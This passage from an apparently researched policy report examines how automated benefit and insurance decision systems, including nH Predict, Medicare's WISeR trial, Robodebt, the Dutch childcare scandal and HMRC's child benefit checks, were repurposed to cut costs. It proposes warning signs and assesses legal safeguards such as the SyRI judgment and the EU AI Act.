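*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS used prior authorization, the requirement that a patient get the insurer's approval before receiving care. The three companies covered about 60% of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for such care about three times as often as requests overall, and Humana refused them more than 16 times as often.

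The subcommittee accused the insurers of "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits", according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). Axios (2024) reports that the subcommittee's majority staff, who were Democrats, wrote the report, and that UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose each year as the company automated its process. After government inspectors also reported on refusals of care after hospital stays, the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in questioning the three insurers, according to Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

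The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter within two years. They are weaker evidence about nH Predict, because they count refusals before a stay begins, while the main accusation is that the program cut short stays already under way. They also include rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the program. The comparison with requests in general proves little by itself, since any insurer has more reason to question an expensive nursing stay than a routine scan.

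### Why the share of appeals won is not an error rate

Potter explains that the 90% error rate many articles report for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, then at those rates 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 refusals, so the 90% figure is consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those refusals were correct, to 99.98%, if all were mistaken.

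As with reviews of Australia's aged care decisions, the few people who appeal may not be typical of the rest. A successful appeal also does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable, since the patient may have sent in a missing medical record. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests another reason appeals succeed. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore find it easier to grant the ones it receives.

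In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of care, so they do not show what nH Predict contributed.

The 90% figure also measures the insurer's decisions rather than the program's forecasts. In the table above, the 18-day forecast was right on average, but stopping payment on day 18 was wrong for three patients. More accurate forecasts would not necessarily prevent this harm, because an insurer can still misuse them.

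### Federal rules and the Lokken lawsuit

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened the rules for private plans in April 2023, after federal inspectors found that insurers were using their own criteria to refuse care that Medicare's rules would cover. Since January 2024, plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance saying that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end payment based on that prediction alone.

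The rule makes a sensible distinction, but it is hard to enforce from outside. An insurer can appear to comply by having a doctor cite Medicare's criteria in every refusal. To find out whether the forecast was the real reason, CMS would need to examine review dates, staff targets and how much the lengths of actual stays varied.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, may make some of that material public. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it stopped covering his care and that his side appealed, but denies that it used nH Predict to refuse coverage.

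Some plaintiffs have weaker cases than others. UnitedHealthcare refused to approve a nursing stay for William Hull on 24 July 2023, but the company says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization that May. If so, nH Predict cannot have caused the refusal.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the contract, and the court will consider whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without showing that any patient needed more care or that the program's forecasts were poor. They could also lose because a doctor made each decision, even if managers were pressing staff to match the forecasts.

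The plaintiffs' claim for damages is also indirect. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by clinicians that they had paid for. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that people cannot sue over prices filed with a regulator.

The plaintiffs have had more success in obtaining documents. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records showing what the developers wanted nH Predict to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce its savings projections for post-hospital care and its records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. It does not have to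 produce the source code or the underlying data. This choice of evidence is reasonable because the allegation is about what managers did with the tool's forecasts. Elkins did not decide whether the program determines coverage.

That question will not reach a trial soon. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) from September extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come even later.

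It is also uncertain whether nH Predict was repurposed. naviHealth's business always included deciding which stays to cover, so controlling costs may have been one of the program's aims from the start. The argument for repurposing is that the company described nH Predict as a planning guide, while STAT found evidence that managers expected stays to match its predictions. The documents on the developers' goals should help settle this if they become public.

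### WISeR: prior authorization in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial, which extends prior authorization in traditional Medicare. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the trial one of the largest expansions of the requirement in the programme's history.

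Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use artificial intelligence. In its request for applications, CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of health care spending. Waste is a real problem, since doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they order more. CMS has been open about wanting to cut spending, so WISeR is not a repurposed system, but it matters here because of how the contractors earn money.

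Each contractor receives a percentage of what Medicare saves through its reviews. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS calculates the payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". This resembles the Dutch business case on benefit fraud, except that the money goes to private companies. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

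CMS does not accept that this rewards refusals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the agency's position: contractors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, and CMS will monitor refusals and can cut a contractor's pay or remove it from the trial. A human clinician must review every refusal, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The appeal safeguard would probably correct only a small share of wrongful refusals. If a contractor earned 10% of savings and wrongly refused 1,000 procedures that cost $5,000 each, it would stand to receive $500,000. If patients appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage, they would overturn about 96 of the refusals, and the contractor would keep $452,000. CMS would have to find most of the other mistakes itself. Doctors may do better by resubmitting a request with more evidence, because the contractor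 earns nothing if Medicare eventually pays.

The first results suggest that CMS was watching, and that it had plenty to find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the agency's records and published letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson describes them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It was supposed to decide within three.
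- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all, CMS wrote on 27 February.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said neither had affected its clinical reviews. Much of this looks like a rushed launch. The resulting delays harm patients, but they are not evidence that the contractors refused care for profit. The question about Virtix's refusals is the most relevant to that concern, and the letters do not resolve it.

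Some of the 16 Washington hospitals surveyed in April reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that about 1,000 pages of other CMS records show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the group that sued, and complaints are not evidence of how common the harm is. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous", while federal officials say prior authorization helps reduce fraud and contain costs.

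The savings may also be smaller than the argument about waste implies. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the services involved. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on these services, and that spending has grown largely because of rising prices, which refusing requests does not lower.

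GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the WISeR trial to Congress before starting it. In June, a Republican-controlled House committee approved a ban on funding for the trial, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal, with Republicans voting against. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it. If the trial survives, it will run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

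## What the cases share, and the warning signs they suggest

The six cases come from three countries and involve five government agencies and a private insurer.

| Case | Original purpose | Pressure | What changed | How long the harm lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Find welfare overpayments | Savings promised in the budget | Averaged income became proof of a debt | 2015 to 2019 | Two court challenges |
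| Dutch childcare benefits | Help working parents pay for childcare | Anger about fraud, later a duty to earn back €25 million a year | Small errors cost parents a whole year's allowance | About 2009 to 2019 | Journalists, MPs and a change in the case law |
| MiDAS | Pay benefits and detect fraud | Auditors' criticism of missed fraud | Mismatches became automatic fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015, longer for people still paying | The agency switched off automatic findings, then settled a lawsuit |
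| US immigration tool | Recommend whom to detain or release | A president's order to end releases | ICE removed "release" from the options | From June 2017, end unknown | Nothing nationwide; a judge restricted the New York office in 2020 |
| Australian aged care tool | Assess need for home support | Limited funds and a demand for uniform decisions | Assessors lost the override | Since November 2025 | Not ended |
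| nH Predict | Forecast nursing stays | A fixed payment per member | Forecasts allegedly became dates for stopping payment | Disputed | Not ended; a lawsuit is pending |

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both went on for years, and the agencies stopped only after outsiders pressed them repeatedly. Internal performance figures gave little warning. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, Australian officials judged the scheme by gross savings rather than accuracy, so a false debt that someone paid counted as a success.

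### Eight warning signs

| Sign | Where it appeared | When someone could first see it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings booked before testing | Robodebt; Dutch benefits | March 2015; 2013 | Ministers and finance officials, then readers of the budget |
| Checks expected to fund themselves | Dutch benefits; weakly in MiDAS | Late summer 2013; 2016 | The ministries involved; Michigan's legislators |
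| Human check or override removed | Robodebt; MiDAS; aged care | Early 2015; before October 2013; 2024 | Designers, consultants and ministers |
| Proof shifted to the person | Robodebt; Dutch benefits; MiDAS | 2015; 2013; 2013 | Designers, then everyone who got a letter |
| Threshold lowered | Robodebt; Dutch benefits; immigration tool | Early 2015; February 2014; January 2014 | Staff who set or applied it |
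| Legal advice missing or unheeded | Robodebt; Dutch benefits | Late 2014; 2009 | Government lawyers and the officials they advised |
| Lost appeals treated as isolated | Robodebt; MiDAS | March 2017; April 2014 | Judges, tribunal members and agency representatives |
| Complaints explained away | Robodebt; Dutch benefits; partly in aged care | 2016; 2017; 2026 | Front-line staff, claimants, charities and ombudsmen |

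nH Predict is missing because the facts are in dispute.

Officials could have seen six of the eight signs before the harm spread, but outsiders could see very few that early, mainly savings figures in a published budget and the wording of the first letters. A journalist or charity with no inside source would do best to start with those.

A savings figure matters most when it is set before the system is tested. Human Services ran its pilot two months after cabinet had approved Robodebt, when the government was already counting on money that a bad result would put at risk. Moynihan describes how senior officials came to treat the expected savings as targets and set problems aside to "just get it done". Checks that have to pay for themselves put an agency under more lasting pressure, because it must find the money again every year.

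To find the third sign, it is more useful to ask whether somebody can see that the system is wrong and act on it without first justifying themselves to a manager. Asking only whether a human is involved will not reliably reveal it. Robodebt and MiDAS removed the person who used to look at the file, but Australia's aged care system kept that person and took away the power to disagree. ICE kept both the officer and the officer's power to override the system, but changed the recommendation.

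A useful test of who bears the burden of proof is what happens to a person who does nothing. Most people in Robodebt's pilot never replied, and replying was risky too. Moynihan writes that some people clicked "Next" at the bottom of a long web page without noticing a line saying that this meant they admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it.

An agency can lower a threshold without changing any scores, as Human Services did when it stopped limiting its checks to the largest discrepancies. Legal advice is a less dependable warning sign. Robodebt's officials ignored a clear legal warning, but the Dutch State Advocate thought the harsh option was arguable, and the change to Australia's aged care tool appears to be lawful. A legal opinion that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people fairly.

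Lost appeals are easy to overlook because they are few. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who criticised Robodebt in 2018, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts. At that rate, 400,000 unlawful debts would lead to about 200 cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read an important ruling or the 2014 legal advice. She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

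The point about volume is fair, but a ruling that averaging cannot prove a debt affects everyone whose income the agency averaged, while a ruling that a payslip was genuine affects one person. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that Human Services nevertheless "felt free to reject the reasoning". The Dutch tax authority kept winning in the highest court until 2019. An agency may rarely lose because its methods are sound, or because the judges are as strict as it is.

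Every benefits agency receives complaints, and many are mistaken, so the agency's reply tells an observer more than the complaint does. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems and sorted institutions' defensive responses into six types:

- denying responsibility;
- denying or playing down the harm;
- restricting ways to challenge the system;
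- defending the algorithm;
- avoiding scrutiny;
- making small concessions or delaying.

Several of these responses appear in the cases here. Dutch officials played down the harm when they called CAF 11 an isolated case, and Human Services made a small concession when it cut Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. But Pi and colleagues chose disputes in which people had already made specific demands of an institution, so their study cannot show how often agencies fix a problem before it becomes a dispute. The warning sign is clearest when unconnected people report the same error and the agency answers each of them separately.

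### Four other explanations

Budget pressure explains the start of Robodebt and the Dutch business case well, but it cannot explain the immigration tool, because ICE would have saved money by releasing people. Hostility to claimants explains that case much better, since the president had promised to be tough on immigrants.

Hostility also explains part of the Dutch scandal. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* traces it to a political shift to the right, particularly after 2010, when Geert Wilders's far-right party began informally supporting the government. The vast majority of victims had immigrant backgrounds. Suspicion of foreigners explains better than any savings target why the risk model used nationality and why a Bulgarian gang's fraud led to stricter treatment of everyone. However, the tax authority adopted all-or-nothing repayment in 2009, before Wilders gained that influence.

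Budget cuts and suspicion also reinforced each other. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the parliamentary hearings showed that officials' focus had shifted from helping people to preventing fraud, while cuts and digitisation left people with less help in filling out forms. The cuts made mistakes more likely, and suspicious officials treated those mistakes as fraud. Hostility does not explain the case of Australia's aged care, where no politician was campaigning against frail older people.

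**Badly written law** is another strong explanation of the Dutch case. The House of Representatives' second committee found that some flaws in the legislation lasted almost two decades because lawmakers would not fix them. In Michigan, the legislature wrote the fourfold penalty that made MiDAS's errors so costly. But the Dutch law did not require all-or-nothing repayment, and the law in Robodebt was clear enough that officials hid their method to avoid having to change the law.

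Bad law may itself result from attempts to save money. Priergaard argues in *The Robodebt Royal Commission Starts Today* that successive Australian governments spent 30 years adding rules to cut the social security budget. The rules confused people and so caused overpayments, which data-matching then turned into debts.

**Incompetence** explains the origins of many errors, including Michigan's failed transfer of old records and the Robodebt team's ignorance of social security law. It explains even better the faults in Australia's more recent Targeted Compliance Framework, which can cut off jobseekers' payments. A review found that officials directly responsible for the system still did not know about its faults in May 2025, though the head of their department had publicly acknowledged them, according to InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

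*Debt by design*, an article in the *Australian Journal of Public Administration*, calls Robodebt intentional rather than a result of mistakes in design or implementation. Officials did choose income averaging deliberately, but the claim goes too far if it means they set out to create false debts.

If incompetence alone caused the errors, some should have favoured claimants, and some did. In 2020 Michigan paid billions of dollars to people who were not entitled to it. Such errors attract less attention because people rarely complain about being overpaid. But incompetence cannot explain why agencies carried on after staff, lawyers or judges had pointed out the error.

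**Dishonest individuals** matter mainly in Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found deceptions that help explain how cabinet and the Ombudsman came to accept the scheme, but not why it appealed to anyone. In the Royal Commission's preface, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, Catherine Holmes describes both "dishonesty and collusion" and how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The scheme also outlasted individual ministers. The Australian Government's *Government Response*, written after a change of ruling party, says one prime minister's government introduced it as a budget measure, a second expanded it and a third defended it.

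The six cases also differ in how clearly they show repurposing. The immigration tool is the clearest example, though budget pressure was not the cause. The Dutch allowance is nearly as clear, but the repurposing involved the whole benefit more than any piece of software. Robodebt and MiDAS come next, since both were enforcement systems from the start. The aged care tool is a weaker example because the government had always planned to use it to allocate funding, and nH Predict is the weakest because the accusation is unproven.

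### The missing successes

The main objection to the eight signs is that all six cases attracted attention because they had gone wrong, or because people said they had. Many agencies have savings targets and no scandal, so a target alone is not enough to cause one. ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a summary of Priergaard's research, says that Australian policymakers introduced new welfare compliance measures almost every year in the decades before Robodebt. The agency that paid benefits did not make policy, so it could meet its annual savings targets only by becoming more efficient or checking people more strictly. In the UK, the government usually expects fraud checks to save at least £3 for every £1 spent, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

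Some of those quieter measures may have done harm that nobody investigated. Even so, studying only the failures cannot show how well a warning sign predicts failure. Suppose 100 programmes have savings targets and five go badly wrong, and the agency had removed a human check in four of those five. We would still need to know how many of the other 95 had also lost a human check.

| | Check rarely removed elsewhere | Check often removed elsewhere |
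|---|---|---|
| Failures with the check removed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Successes with the check removed | 10 of 95 | 76 of 95 |
| Chance of failure once the check is gone | 4 in 14 (29%) | 4 in 80 (5%) |

Removing the check is a useful warning sign in the first column but not in the second, where 5% of programmes fail whether or not they remove it. A study of scandals can fill in only the top row.

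*Beyond Explanation* (2026), a recent comparative study, lists 30 disputes over government benefits, including Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal, but it too covers only systems that people had reason to challenge. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, apply methods from safety engineering to the Dutch case and write that researchers still lack comprehensive concepts for hazards of this kind. Possible successes are also hard to judge. *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* (Dunton, 2025) reports that UK auditors praised the Department for Work and Pensions for reducing benefit overpayments, but a fall in overpayments doesn't measure how many correct payments an agency stopped.

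Comparing the same agency before and after a change avoids some of this difficulty. Human Services had matched tax and benefit records for years, under the same kind of pressure to save, while officers still checked the files. According to ANU's summary, the new element in Robodebt was full automation, from the calculation to the debt notice. This suggests that removing the check did more damage than the savings target alone. But the number of reviews rose sharply at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing the check from the effect of the increase in reviews.

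All this makes the signs reasons to look more closely at a programme. They cannot yet tell anyone how likely it is to fail.

### A test: child benefit and travel records in the UK

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. Most of the claimants were still entitled to it. The warning signs were not drawn from this case, so it offers a modest test of them. Like the other cases, it became known through its failures, so it can show whether officials could have seen the signs in time, but not how often the signs appear in programmes that go well.

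HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and may have no contact with them between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. The Home Office, which holds the travel records, advised that they could only be a starting point for enquiries. The records come mainly from information that airlines submit before departure and can include people who cancelled their trips.

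**Savings booked before testing** was partly present. HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 and used interim results to secure money for a full programme in that autumn's budget. It forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent. Unlike Human Services in 2015, HMRC had some real results to go on, but it then changed the process that had produced them.

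During the pilot, experienced staff first checked the tax system for signs of continuing UK employment and removed 13% of the matches before contacting anyone. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff moved this check to the end of the process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the experienced staff were not available in time and that the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The government said in a written answer that it had left out the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC emphasised that staff, not a computer, decided to suspend each payment, but without the earlier check those staff no longer had the information that would have cleared many of the claimants.

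**The burden of proof** fell on claimants even in the pilot, because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. In the full programme, it also replaced a 14-question form with one of 73 questions for trips to most European countries. In The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a supermarket worker said he was furious at "having to prove that I live in my own country", when his tax records would have shown it.

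HMRC lowered the threshold by accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the full programme covered five years, and HMRC noticed the change only after the programme had started. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence from before the child was born.

Officials could therefore have spotted most of these changes between May and August 2025, before they greatly increased the number of enquiries in mid-September. The board that approved the data-sharing gave its final approval in July without having heard about the changes.

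The National Audit Office's figures, from April 2026, allow a comparison of the two stages.

| | Pilot | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible people among those whose payments stopped | 39% | 59% |

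By late July, HMRC had closed 23,700 cases and confirmed about 14,400 people (61%) as eligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, the share was 90%. People there often fly out of a local airport and come home across the land border with Ireland, where no airline records their return.

These percentages are less exact than they look. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably cleared some who were not entitled. But it also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may still have been living in the UK. Early counts were especially misleading because eligible families answered first, so only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) gives a higher count of restored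 payments than the later number of people confirmed eligible, possibly because HMRC restarted some payments before it reached a final decision.

HMRC's practice of stopping payments before asking questions harmed more people than its decision to drop the employment check, though that was also a serious mistake. If HMRC had kept the check and it had cleared the same 5,327 people in advance, about 9,000 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments. HMRC had already suspended payments first in the pilot, where nearly four in ten of those suspended turned out to be eligible. It regarded the pilot as a success because its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time, and it even took the results as support for immediate suspension.

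**The last three signs were largely absent from the HMRC case.** HMRC had a legal basis for using the data, there is no record of it ignoring lost appeals, and it responded to complaints fairly quickly. By mid-October, a surge in calls had made the problem obvious. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, but it stopped opening new ones at the end of the month. It brought back a simpler employment check, apologised and repaid what it had withheld. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases in which people were eligible. In Australia, by contrast, nearly three years passed between the first wave of public complaints about Robodebt and the government's decision to stop it.

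The first five signs may help predict whether a system will harm people, and the other three may help predict how long the harm will last, but a single case cannot establish that. HMRC could also back down more easily than Human Services, since it had never claimed that travel records proved anything and had no hidden legal advice to protect.

Incompetence explains the decision to drop the check better than budget pressure does. HMRC's internal auditors found that no senior official was responsible for the project and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of changing it. No published document shows that anyone dropped the check to meet the savings forecast. But a slow manual check would have been hard to keep, because HMRC planned to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year and had started four months late without the staff it needed.

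HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and now gives people at least a month to reply before it stops their payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases, and slightly more than half of those people were eligible. The enquiries still reach many families who have done nothing wrong, but receiving a letter does them far less harm than losing a payment.

The savings forecast has begun to influence the programme more openly. In September 2026, Marks told MPs that HMRC expected to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024 and was working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel records, much as HMRC did by accident in 2025. Marks promised to exclude absences from before a claim began and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same reason. If HMRC goes ahead, it will be searching more records partly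 to reduce the shortfall, this time with Parliament informed in advance.

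## Safeguards against repurposing, and how well they hold

HMRC stopped its faulty checks within weeks of the surge in calls, largely of its own accord. Safeguards matter most when an institution does not want to stop. Most safeguards block only one or two of the five changes that can repurpose a system, and many rely on the institution itself to operate them.

### Independent legal advice before approval

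Officials won approval for Robodebt after removing a warning that it needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission argues that the most effective way to prevent a repeat is to require a competent independent lawyer to confirm in writing that such a measure is lawful before it reaches the cabinet's spending committee. The department would attach this opinion to its proposal. This could stop an agency from using data unlawfully or reversing the burden of proof without legal authority.

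The Royal Commission's own recommendations are less strict. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) gives their status in November 2024.

| Recommendation | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | Every proposal says whether it needs a change in the law | Implemented |
| 15.2 | Departments attach any legal advice on that point | Implemented, but with summaries instead of the full advice |
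| 15.3 | The proposal says whether the government's own solicitors agree with the advice | Implemented |
| 15.4 | The checklist names the legal risks and who advised on them | Implemented |
| 15.5 | Departments record the assumptions and data behind compliance measures | Ongoing |

In February 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the anti-corruption commission that all five were in place. The commission considered them sufficient and said they included requirements to obtain independent legal advice. But 15.2 and 15.3, as published by the government, apply only to advice that a department already has, so a department that fears unfavourable advice can still choose not to seek it.

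The government prefers summaries because it thinks they help ministers more than full opinions. This view is reasonable, since the commission heard that ministers on the spending committee paid little attention to attachments. But officials who can leave a legal warning out of a proposal can also write a misleading summary. A short statement signed by the independent lawyer and placed in the summary itself would reduce the risk that ministers overlook the legal advice or that officials misrepresent it.

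A lawyer can assess only the scheme that officials describe. Mark Withnell told colleagues in 2015 that Robodebt would not use averaging, and a lawyer given the same description might have approved the scheme. A legal opinion would be more reliable if the lawyer had to follow one realistic case from the first data match to the demand for payment.

Legal advice does little to prevent repurposing that is lawful. It would probably not have preserved the override in Australia's aged care system, and the Dutch State Advocate considered all-or-nothing repayment legally arguable. Legal advice also covers only changes that reach cabinet, so it would have missed HMRC's decision, made at a staff workshop, to move its employment check.

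### Keeping recovered money out of the agency's budget

When funding depends on how much money checks recover, a government can weaken the incentive to find debts by paying for the checks from ordinary spending and sending the recovered money to the treasury. The best evidence for this is the Dutch business case, under which staff postponed dealing with parents' objections to earn back the cost of their own department's checks. With ordinary funding, they would have had less reason to delay.

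Separating an agency from the penalty money it collects is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In Michigan, the legislature took money from the penalty fund to balance the state budget, so moving penalties out of an agency's control can give politicians the same incentive. Robodebt's savings counted towards the whole government's budget, and the pressure reached Human Services through its targets. Keeping the recovered money away from the department would not have removed those targets.

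A stricter rule would bar a government from booking any savings until a pilot had measured how many of the debts were correct. Recommendation 15.5 does part of this, and 15.6 requires departments to give the finance department the basis for their savings estimates so that it can test the estimates. The Australian Government listed 15.6 as implemented in 2024. Even a tested estimate can be wrong if the agency later changes the process, as HMRC did. None of the cases includes an agency that switched from self-funding to ordinary funding, so they don't show how large the effect of switching would be.

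### Purpose limitation and the SyRI judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids them to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new use is compatible, an organisation must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. This rule, known as purpose limitation, directly targets the simplest form of repurposing, in which an agency puts existing information to a new use.

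The rule against incompatible uses of data has a large exception. A government can pass a law permitting such a use if the law is necessary and proportionate to an important public objective. The regulation's list of these objectives includes budgetary and tax matters and social security, where pressure to repurpose data is strongest. A broadly worded purpose also leaves an agency much freedom. If an agency collects data "to pay the correct benefit", it can lower a threshold or remove an override without changing the stated purpose.

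The most important test of these limits in welfare came in the Netherlands. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and other matters, then flag people for investigation. Civil rights groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

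The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. Neither the court nor the people affected could therefore check how SyRI worked. The court also found too few safeguards to keep the use of data limited and necessary, and it saw a risk of bias because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

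The plaintiffs won without having to prove that SyRI had caused anyone to be wrongly accused. This is a major advantage over appeals, which usually begin only after someone has suffered a loss. But the legislation had been in force for more than five years by the time of the judgment, which did not rule out a better-drafted law. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", that allows certain partnerships of public bodies to pool and analyse data. Data protection law also failed to prevent the tax authority's discriminatory use of nationality, which the regulator condemned only after it had ended.

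### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer, who uses it. Providers of "high-risk" systems have much heavier duties than deployers. They must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and, before anyone uses the system, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

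Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a city buys software that predicts which families will need help with their forms, then uses the predictions to decide whose benefits to stop. The city, rather than the company that sold the software, would be responsible for testing and documenting the new use, as if it had built the system. If a system is already high-risk, changing its intended purpose can count as a substantial modification, which brings similar duties.

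This is the closest that any of these laws comes to naming repurposing as the problem, but it has three weaknesses:

- An agency can lower a threshold, or stop staff from overriding results, and say that the intended purpose is the same.
- For benefit systems, the provider carries out the required assessment itself.
- The Act does not cover systems that only apply rules written entirely by people. Robodebt, MiDAS and ICE's scoring table would probably fall outside it, while nH Predict and the Dutch risk model would count as AI.

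Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator of the results. They must update the assessment only if they consider that something in it has changed, so an agency that sees a stricter threshold as routine tuning need not update it.

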